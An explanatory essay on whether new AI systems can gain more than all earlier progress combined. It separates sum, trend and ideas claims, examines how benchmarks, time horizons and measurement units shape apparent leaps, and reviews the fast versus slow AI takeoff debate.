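# Can a new AI system gain more than all earlier research steps combined? Discontinuous and cumulative progress in AI

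## The claim, the case against it and the terms needed

Researchers who study progress in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the size of its steps. Some hold that a few large advances account for most of what AI systems can now do. Others hold that each new system mainly recombines methods, data and machinery that many people built up over decades, and adds little by comparison. The disagreement becomes concrete when a company presents a new product as a bigger improvement than everything before it combined.

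In November 2016, Google announced in *Found in translation* that Google Translate was improving "more in a single leap" than in the previous ten years combined. The service had run for ten years on phrase-based translation, a statistical method that breaks a sentence into pieces and translates the pieces. Its replacement, neural machine translation, handles the sentence as a whole. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, repeated the line in a post that 9to5Google reproduced. In September 2016, Le and Schuster had introduced the system in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* and described its gains as the largest so far in machine translation quality.

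The November announcement gave no figures for either side of the comparison, and the new method at first covered only eight language pairs in a service that supported 103 languages. Google also said that neural translation had been producing good research results for a few years. So at least part of what users saw as one leap came from several years of research that reached the product on a single day.

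The opposing case is that AI progress is cumulative, meaning that each advance depends on many earlier contributions and adds to them. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, gives the example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. About 15 people built it in roughly four years, using tools that millions of others had developed. Tomasik also points out that neural networks, the family of methods behind most current AI, developed in stages: the perceptron (a very simple early network), networks with several layers, backpropagation (a procedure for correcting a network from its errors), and so on up to the deep networks of recent years. This history shows that each method built on earlier ones, but not that the stages were of similar size. One stage could still account for most of the progress.

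The account should also include failed attempts. The essay *Timing Technology* argues that famous successes overshadow many predecessors who tried the same thing but had unlucky timing, and that several people usually arrive at the same invention independently. If so, the idea behind a winning product was often not new. Evidence from particular systems would still be needed to show whether the winners learned anything from those who failed.

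### Models, benchmarks and trend lines

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs examples or tasks through the model, scores the results, changes the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers increase it by using more chips or running them for longer.

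Compute matters here because a model can improve a great deal when its developers use more of it with familiar methods. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". Astra was also trained in OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 of the specialised chips known as GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full breadth of human ability.)

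To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. A model scores well if it finishes the games without using many more moves than a typical person. Its score can also depend on the harness, the software around the model, which determines among other things how much of its earlier work the model can still use at the next move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features.

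A trend line shows how scores have changed over time, and extending it gives a forecast. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Since then the best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. A model that scored 7 points above that line would be half a year ahead of the trend.

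A discontinuity, which is a sudden advance far above what the past trend predicted, is usually measured in such years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines its size as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. The research group says it uses judgment to decide how to extend the past trend, and that judgment can matter a lot. Among models without the reasoning technique, the best ECI score rose by only 6 points a year, so the same 7 points would amount to more than a year of progress on that slower trend. The scores are also estimates. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a score of 162.5 with a 90 percent confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so an apparent lead of two or three months over the trend could be measurement error.

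Finally, a chart of progress can have a linear or a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the one from 50 to 100, because both are doublings. A quantity that doubles every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart and an ever steeper curve on a linear one.

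The size of a jump can change enormously depending on whether progress is measured in doublings or linearly. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, uses the example of explosives. A weight of explosive that would have destroyed one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand once nuclear weapons existed. That is fewer than two doublings over 1,100 years and then more than eleven at once, which Grace puts at roughly 6,000 years of progress. Measured linearly, in stumps per century, the same jump is equal to millions of years of progress.

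### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who describes a product as a larger step than all its predecessors together could mean any of three things:

- The sum claim: the system's gain in capability exceeds the sum of all earlier gains.
- The trend claim: the system arrived well above the level that the past trend predicted for its date.
- The ideas claim: the system's own new ideas contributed more to its performance than all earlier ideas did.

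Google's sentence about its translation service is a sum claim covering only ten years. It implies neither of the other two claims, though a reader can easily come away believing both.

An invented case makes this plain. A laboratory releases one model a year and tests each on the same very large set of problems.

| Year | Problems solved | Gain over the year before | All earlier gains together |
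|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 81 | 54 | 27 |

The fifth model gains 54 problems, twice what all the earlier models gained together, so the sum claim is true. The trend claim is false because the score has tripled every year, and anyone who plotted the first four results on a logarithmic scale would have predicted a score of 81 this year. The laboratory could have made the sum claim every year, since it holds for any score that more than doubles at each release.

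To test the ideas claim, suppose that each year the laboratory doubles its training compute, which doubles the score, and adds one new method, which multiplies the score by one and a half, so that the score triples. Removing the newest method from the fifth model lowers its score from 81 to 54, a loss of 27 problems. Removing the three methods from years two, three and four instead lowers it to 24, a loss of 57. The older methods together therefore add more to the fifth model's score than the newest one does, so the ideas claim is false too.

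The example is simpler than real cases in one respect, because its methods all work independently of one another. A real method may help only in combination with another, or only in a very large model, and then there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. This makes the ideas claim the hardest of the three to test.

The trend claim can also be true when the sum claim is false. AI Impacts cites computer chess, where the best rating jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of earlier progress. That jump was well above trend but much smaller than the total progress of the preceding decades.

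At the other extreme, the first step away from zero always exceeds everything before it. AI Impacts gives the deliberately silly example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which is an infinitely large jump on the years-of-progress measure. The group treats these cases separately because every measure that starts at zero has such a jump.

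New benchmarks often start close to zero, which matters when interpreting a very high score on one. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every frontier model tested on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared scored below 1 percent, with the best at 0.50 percent. By the time GPT-6 Astra was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is 32.5 points higher, so the sum claim holds narrowly for Astra on this benchmark.

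The claim holds by a far wider margin in the launch table. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model. These scores come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 percent. TNW also reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had built a harness with which the older Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. If that result were the baseline, Astra could have gained almost nothing.

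The evidence on the trend claim is mixed. ARC Prize described Astra as a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but it based this on a single young benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, where Astra was far ahead of its rivals. On the Intelligence Index, which pools many benchmarks and also appeared in OpenAI's table, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9. The index's publisher soon released a harder version, on which Astra led Sol by 6 points but tied with another rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

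On the ideas claim, OpenAI wrote that Astra "brings together years of research and big bets", which is close to the cumulative view. It did not say how much of the gain came from new methods, old methods or the larger training run. Some of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 needed no new model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* traced part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and dropped older parts of the record as a game went on. The fix was to keep the reasoning and summarise long records instead of cutting them.

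### Why forecasters care

Of the three, the trend claim matters most to people who try to predict AI. They can estimate when AI will reach some level from how fast it is progressing and how far it has to go, or from how quickly automation replaces workers. Grace observes that such indicators are valuable if AI reaches that level by a continuation of existing processes, and much less informative if progress is abrupt.

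The question also matters in practice. If powerful AI arrives gradually, people will see it coming and can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments will have time to respond. If it arrives in a sudden jump, safeguards would have to be ready beforehand, without a period of trial and error. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this contrast. AI Impacts adds that a large discontinuity could give a single party a decisive advantage.

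The sum claim doesn't help a forecaster in this way, because in the invented laboratory it was true every year even though every year's result was predictable. But even a smooth trend helps only forecasters who track the right measure. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year while outsiders can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. People learn that the rate never changed only after someone finds the right measure.

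Most of the debate over large and small steps has been about future AI, especially how suddenly it will surpass human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, is the best-known advocate of the view that this will happen in a sudden leap. The economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side against him in a 2008 blog debate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has been the leading gradualist since publishing the essay *Takeoff Speeds* in 2018, though he puts the chance of a fast transition at about one in three. Katja Grace began a list of past cases of abrupt technological progress to learn what they look like and when they happen. Brian Tomasik expects a gradual transition that many parts of society go through together, but he doesn't rule out that a single project could get far ahead of the others.

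## How the unit of measurement decides whether a gain exceeds the sum

The invented laboratory could make the sum claim every year because its score tripled at each release. The general condition takes two lines to derive. Let C₀ be the level from which the counting starts, P the level of the best system so far, and N the level of the new system. All the earlier steps together come to P − C₀, however many there were, and the newest step is N − P. The newest step exceeds all the earlier ones together when

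N − P > P − C₀, which is the same as N > 2P − C₀.

If the count starts at or near zero, the new system must more than double the previous best (N > 2P) for its gain to exceed all earlier gains combined.

A new gain is more likely to exceed all earlier gains combined if the earlier gains are measured from a starting level well above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random scores 25 percent. Suppose the best score then rises from 60 to 96 percent. This gain of 36 points is larger than the earlier gain if that is measured from random guessing (35 points), but smaller if it is measured from zero (60 points). Both starting levels are defensible. Researchers who measure the benefit of a single innovation face a similar choice, because the result depends on which older algorithm they compare it with.

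Anything that keeps growing exponentially will repeatedly gain more than all its earlier gains combined. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, a 1978 article by Bartlett, retells the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks a king for one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Each square takes one grain more than all the earlier squares combined. The fourth, for example, takes 8 grains when the first three hold 7.

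Bartlett applies this to a speech of April 1977, in which President Carter told Americans that people had used more oil in the 1950s than in all of earlier history, and had done so again in the 1960s. Steady growth of 7 percent a year produces this result because it doubles consumption every ten years, so neither decade needed unusual growth.

On a logarithmic scale, the eleventh doubling adds only a tenth of the distance that the first ten covered. The condition for exceeding the sum becomes N/P > P/C₀, which means that the new system must multiply the level by more than all the earlier steps together did. Steady exponential growth never does this after the first step, but a large enough jump can, as nuclear weapons did in Grace's example of explosives.

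### Release dates and version names

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that their time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The table shows what happens if a company follows a seven-month doubling curve exactly and changes only how often it releases a version. The table measures progress from zero.

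| Time between releases | New version compared with the last | Newest gain as a share of all earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 times | 10 percent |
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 35 percent |
| 7 months | 2 times | 100 percent |
| 12 months | 3.28 times | 228 percent |

Every yearly release gains more than twice as much as all earlier releases combined, while no monthly release gains more than its predecessors combined. The technology is the same in each row, and customers have the same product after a year.

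Real models show the same dependence. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Measured in hours, Opus 4.6 added more than all earlier AI progress combined. But if Anthropic had released a model with an eight-hour horizon in between, the two steps would have been three hours and four hours, and neither would have exceeded the total before it. Measured in doublings, the step to Opus 4.6 was only about a fifth as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

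Model names can also affect how large a gain appears. In METR's estimates from January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, a sixtyfold increase from one numbered model to the next. But about four months before GPT-5, OpenAI had released o3, which has a horizon of 121 minutes. GPT-5 added 93 minutes to that, which is less than o3 had already reached.

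These estimates are also rough. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the twelve-hour estimate literally, because the test has few very long tasks and their times are often guesses. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, the model hardly improved on Opus 4.5, and at the upper end, it gained about twelve times as much as all earlier models combined.

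An error that affects all models equally matters less than separate uncertainty about each model, which can reverse the answer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, both sides of the condition grow by that factor, and the sum claim comes out the same.

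### Capability has no natural unit

Nobody has found a unit of AI capability that works like the kilogram, which is the same amount of weight whether one adds it to a suitcase or a ship. Such a unit would make it easy to choose between hours and doublings of hours. Each of the common measures fails in a different way.

Percentage scores cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Once the best score on a benchmark has reached 50 percent, no later model can gain more than all earlier progress combined, counted from zero, however capable it is. It is also unclear whether to count successes or failures. A model that goes from 90 to 99 percent gives 10 percent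 more correct answers but 90 percent fewer wrong ones.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid the ceiling. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 76 percent, whether the two are beginners or champions. If each new chess program is 200 points stronger than the one before, the steps are equal on the rating scale, and none outweighs all the earlier ones. But each 200 points also multiplies the odds of winning against a fixed opponent by a little more than three, so when progress is measured in odds, each new program gains more than all the earlier steps combined. Both calculations use the same games and measure only the chance of winning. The best chess programs almost never lose to people, so their odds are enormous, but that doesn't mean they play millions of times better.

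The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a related idea to combine many benchmarks. In the method that Ho and colleagues describe, every model has a capability C and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve, and a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known results. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73 percent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. A rise from 50 to 73 percent therefore counts as the same amount of progress as a rise from 88 to 95. The two rises are equal because of the curve chosen, and a different S-shaped curve would space the models differently.

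The zero point and the size of the unit are also arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if you add one number to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a positive number and divide the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index rescales these numbers, which is why Claude Fable 5 can score 162.5. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call one model twice as capable as another because its score is twice as high, and testing whether one gain exceeds the sum of earlier gains requires choosing a model to count from.

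A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its general capability predicted. A model could therefore improve a lot at one kind of work while its index score rises only a little.

The clearest evidence that the unit decides whether a gain exceeds the sum is Ho and colleagues' comparison of their capability scale with METR's time horizons. The two measures are closely correlated, but a fixed step on the capability scale multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which by their formula multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. The same progress therefore appears as equal yearly steps on the capability scale, none larger than all earlier gains combined, while in hours every year's gain is larger than all earlier gains combined.

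The better reading depends on what the numbers are for. Hours are arguably a real unit, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But the time people need for a task can rise very steeply with its difficulty. A mathematics student may need weeks for a proof that a professor finishes in an afternoon, and few people would use that ratio to say how many times better the professor is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, and cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of professional work, because the test tasks are self-contained and far tidier than most jobs.

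Doublings of the horizon aren't equal steps either. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and fits a flexible curve from human time to difficulty, using METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The only constraint is that difficulty can't fall as tasks get longer. This curve predicted held-out results better than METR's assumption did. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for these models than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

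The various measures usually agree on which of two models is better, but they disagree on how large one gain is relative to another. A claim that a product is a bigger advance "in capability" than all its predecessors combined depends on those relative sizes, so it cannot be checked until someone specifies a unit, such as hours on METR's tasks or points on a named test.

### Measures that start at zero

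When a measure has never changed, as with the first scooter, P equals C₀ and the condition simplifies to N > P, which any improvement satisfies.

AI Impacts considers whether such a first step could matter. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised the most joy a roller coaster had ever caused from zero to some positive amount, and people care about joy. New technologies also sometimes start surprisingly high on a measure. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and its inventors didn't have to start with an atom-sized machine and gradually enlarge it. Perhaps the first artificial general intelligence will start high on some measure that matters.

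AI Impacts answers that an important measure nearly always has a broader, related measure with a history. Miles per dollar improves more abruptly for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more abruptly for scooters than for transport as a whole. If a new kind of system suddenly had some trait that could transform the economy, older measures such as the ability to turn resources into profit should jump as well. The group knows of no counterexample, though it admits that it may not have looked at very broad measures in the right way.

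The same check works for abilities that people name only after a model has shown them. The number of enjoyable computer games made by an AI model was zero until recently, but the human labour that goes into an enjoyable game, with whatever tools are available, can be traced back several decades. If a new model makes a large difference, it should also show up in the amount of labour.

### Thresholds and emergent abilities

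Small improvements can also look like leaps when success requires many things to go right. An example is a task with 20 steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently, where a single failure ruins the result.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 98 percent |

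Raising reliability from 95 to 99 percent per step raises the chance of completing a 20-step task from 36 to 82 percent. Measured by task success, this gain of 46 points is larger than all earlier gains combined. Measured per step, the same improvement adds 4 points to the earlier 95. The effect is milder for real agents than in the table because they can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. Longer tasks also need higher reliability before success rises steeply. At 99 percent per step, the chance of completing a 100-step task is still only 37 percent. One smooth improvement in reliability can therefore produce a series of apparent jumps, each on longer tasks than the one before.

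Any pass mark can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this for a benchmark that records only whether a model's underlying score is above a threshold. As models grow, the underlying scores can shift smoothly while the share above the threshold rises sharply.

Researchers argued about this after Wei and colleagues published a paper on "emergent abilities" in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they call an ability emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale (model size or training compute) and well above chance beyond it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities might appear just as unexpectedly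 when developers trained larger models.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has five digits and the benchmark counts it only if all five are correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time succeeds on 3 percent of the problems. At 80 percent per digit it succeeds on 33 percent, and at 95 percent on 77 percent. The ability seems to appear almost suddenly when only complete answers count, even though accuracy on single digits and the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer improve steadily.

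Later work partly supports both sides. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, the choice of metric explains some of the reported sharp transitions but not all. Several studies between 2024 and 2026 found such transitions even in continuous metrics, in the errors on individual examples and in a model's internal representations during a single training run. The survey leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanism.

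Some recent jumps, like the earlier ones described as a mirage, appear to come from how results are scored. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) reports testing nine systems on problems with exact answers. One group of six problems required calculating the scale at which a quantity crosses a threshold. Eight systems solved none of them and the strongest solved all six. The paper attributes the jump to all-or-nothing scoring and finds no break in the systems' underlying confidence. With only six problems and nine systems, the test was also unlikely to show an intermediate score.

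Even a real transition of this kind is not evidence for the trend claim, because the emergence debate is about changes with model size or training compute, while the trend claim is about changes over time. If developers increase compute steadily, an ability can appear abruptly at a certain scale while the models' overall scores stay on their usual trend line.

Schaeffer's argument has a limit that matters for users of AI. A bookkeeper can't use a sum with only four of its five digits right, so the harsh metric is the correct one for that purpose, and the jump in complete answers is as real as any other improvement. Someone tracking the smoother metric could have predicted that jump.

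### Sudden jumps as users report them

Most people judge AI progress by the products they use. The best-known case is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI seemed to much of the public to change overnight. ChatGPT was built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and programmers could already pay to use closely related models. The launch added a free web page and further training for conversation. Many of the new users had never tried a language model, so they measured the gain from zero.

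Experienced users provide a better test because they can compare a new model with earlier ones. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) identifies three moments when large language models (LLMs) seemed to become much more capable. Willison is a programmer who helped create the web framework Django and regularly writes about AI models.

The first of the three was in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models. Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, became reliable enough for Willison's daily work. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which could find a solution by brute force if it had a clear goal and the right tools. The third came in September and October 2026, when models became good at 3D modelling and at making fun games.

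Other programmers agree about November 2025. LeadDev, a trade publication, quotes the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who called the releases of that November and December a "tipping point". In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) describes giving up writing code by hand around that time, after almost four decades. These reports aren't fully independent, because the LeadDev article also quotes Willison's description of the moment.

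In METR's January estimates, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, and GPT-5, the best of the earlier models in that set, has 214. The gain of 106 minutes is about half of GPT-5's horizon, so the model that so many programmers remember as a leap does not satisfy the sum claim. Opus 4.6 does satisfy it on Cotra's figures, and it isn't among Willison's three inflection points. The confidence intervals are wide enough to leave some doubt about both results, but a user's sense of a leap seems to be a poor guide to which release increased the measured horizon most.

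Willison's own explanation is consistent with a threshold effect. In January 2026, he wrote that models get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". Before Opus 4.5, he had to correct the coding agent so often that it didn't clearly speed up his work.

Suppose an agent saves its user 30 minutes when it gets a task right, but the user loses 45 minutes to checking and repair when it gets one wrong. At a success rate of 55 percent, the user loses almost 4 minutes per task on average. At 65 percent, the user saves almost 4 minutes. A sensible programmer ignores the first agent and uses the second all day, so the improvement will feel much larger than ten points.

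Several things besides the models affect when people notice a gain. In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, Alderson at first saw no difference between Opus 4.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.5, and later found that Opus could work for an hour or more without correction. Willison recalls that many programmers tried the new agents over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work in January. He paired Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 in that January note but with the GPT-5.1 models in the November article, so even a careful observer's dates are imprecise.

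Access also matters. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, the stronger model behind Fable 5, in April 2026, two months before Willison could use either. The evidence on games is the weakest, because the conditions changed along with the model. In August, games built by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra were dull. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded with a different game, after Willison explicitly asked it to make the game much more fun and it spent twelve hours testing and adjusting it. Willison doesn't report giving the older models the same chance.

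Willison is also undecided about whether the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, is another inflection point or "just another incremental improvement". The answer likely depends on what people find they can do with the model. If the answer were visible in the model itself, three weeks of heavy use would probably have settled it.

People who talk of leaps can reasonably reply that a business cares whether the work gets done, and a small underlying gain can change that if it crosses a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one can reach the next island.

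But AI Impacts also gives a theoretical reason not to expect such jumps in value, though it isn't sure how well the evidence supports it. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would know this and would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The gun would arrive early and at a very high price, so buyers would get a much better weapon, but no sudden jump in usefulness for the money.

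The argument works only if people can see the threshold in advance. In Willison's case, nobody had worked out beforehand how low a coding agent's error rate had to be for the agent to pay for itself, and the price did not immediately rise to absorb the benefit. Later in 2026, Willison argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had found products that customers badly want. He pointed to companies surprised by the size of their AI bills and to strong rumours of Anthropic's first profitable quarter. This evidence is weak, but it suggests that the economic effect in programming followed within months.

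The effect on the whole economy should be more gradual. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of capability will bring sudden economic change, because firms must build products, train staff and reorganise before they benefit, which has taken decades in the past. They also expect useful automation to reach different industries at very different times. Programmers can experience an abrupt change while the total effect across all occupations grows smoothly.

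The economic reply therefore supports only the claim that a small gain can be worth more to a particular group of users than all the earlier gains were, which is narrower than the sum claim. It does not support the ideas claim, since in the coding agent example the last ten points are valuable only because earlier work had already brought the success rate to 55 percent.

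## Arguments for large and for small research steps

Some research steps might be large in themselves, not only in their effect on users. Yudkowsky and others who expect such steps in AI have four main reasons: intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, small changes separated humans from other apes, a small team may have an insight that its rivals lack, and AI that does AI research may make later steps larger. Their critics answer each reason and add three general reasons to expect small steps. These arguments matter mainly for the trend claim, although some also affect how much credit new ideas deserve.

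### One simple algorithm

AI Impacts reconstructs this argument roughly as follows:

1. People usually discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps in one.
2. If the technology is also very valuable, each of those steps brings a huge gain.
3. Intelligence, or something close to it, is both simple and valuable.
4. So whoever finds the algorithm behind it will make a huge gain at once.

The third premise has some support. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and the kinds of thinking needed to play the board game Go may cover a large class of intellectual work. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky thought about ten insights separated existing AI from the human level, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. Hanson expected most useful tools to need thousands of small insights.

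AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps are rare. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to show that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The conclusion also fails if researchers already have the algorithm. If that algorithm is deep learning, most of the remaining work is adding hardware and making adjustments, which would normally bring gradual gains.

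The third premise may also be false. In *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, Tomasik expects intelligence to emerge from many interacting components, as an economy does. He contrasts this with flight and nuclear weapons, which rest on fairly simple physics. He calls his view an intuition and says neither side has a conclusive argument.

In computer science, one idea can bring an enormous gain. A naive way to sort a list compares every item with every other, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. Better methods need roughly n log₂ n comparisons for n items, which is about 15 times less work for 100 items and about 50,000 times less for a million.

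After Christiano published his essay on takeoff speeds, a reader suggested that a discovery of this kind could cause a jump in AI. Christiano asked for a past case with a significant economic effect, but the reader could offer only an unpublished and rather academic one. The reader also guessed that most problems go through such a change at most twice ever, because once people have a method close to the best possible one, no further giant gain is possible.

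### From apes to humans

Astral Codex Ten reports that a chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase had fairly unremarkable results, but the second was followed by language, mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky adds that natural selection works by adding a modest number of genes, so the underlying change in design must have been small. He concludes that if a small change to an ape's brain can have such effects, a small change to an AI system may too.

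The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. It took about 7 million years, or 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of the history of AI research is about one year. Astral Codex Ten makes this comparison but calls it very forced, since nothing suggests that evolution and AI research progress at proportional speeds.

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could lie unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. But AI companies look for abilities that customers will pay for, so they should find an easy improvement long before it can produce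 such a leap.

Both sides can accept that simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at accumulating culture. A commenter in the discussion of *continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that this favours a fast transition, because if only complicated changes could produce the leap, there would be little reason to expect AI researchers to find the equivalent. Christiano's case depends on researchers finding the simple changes early, while the systems that contain them are still weak. Yudkowsky doubts that they will. He agrees that engineers have different aims from evolution, but argues that a small change with a large effect still exists among the possible designs, and that somebody may find it before anyone has built a mediocre version.

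AI Impacts raises another doubt, that humans may owe their success less to superior individual minds than to language and other ways of sharing what they learn. If so, the decisive change was that innovations began to accumulate, which fits the cumulative view of progress fairly well.

Yudkowsky's own account doesn't attribute human intelligence entirely to the last change either. He once sketched it as perception, memory, concepts and practical skill, all of which chimpanzees have, plus some reflection. The reflection could have its effect only because the other abilities were there. So the example gives some support to the trend claim but none to the ideas claim. It is weak evidence about AI in any case, and the debate persuaded Astral Codex Ten not to put much weight on it.

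### An insight that rivals lack

A small team can make a discovery and keep it secret. In software, it can also turn an idea into a working product quickly, because it needs no factory. So the team could overtake everyone else before they know there is anything to copy. Yudkowsky's favourite example is Bitcoin. He says that a year before it appeared, no cryptocurrency had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

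Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will usually make the worse version first. In his later debate with Yudkowsky, he added that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it takes the lead. The table gives an invented case in which an established technology improves by 10 percent a year and a new one starts at a tenth of its level but doubles every year.

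| Year | Established technology | New technology | Best available | Rise in the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 110 | 20 | 110 | 10 percent |
| 2 | 121 | 40 | 121 | 10 percent |
| 3 | 133 | 80 | 133 | 10 percent |
| 4 | 146 | 160 | 160 | 20 percent |
| 5 | 161 | 320 | 320 | 100 percent |
| 6 | 177 | 640 | 640 | 100 percent |

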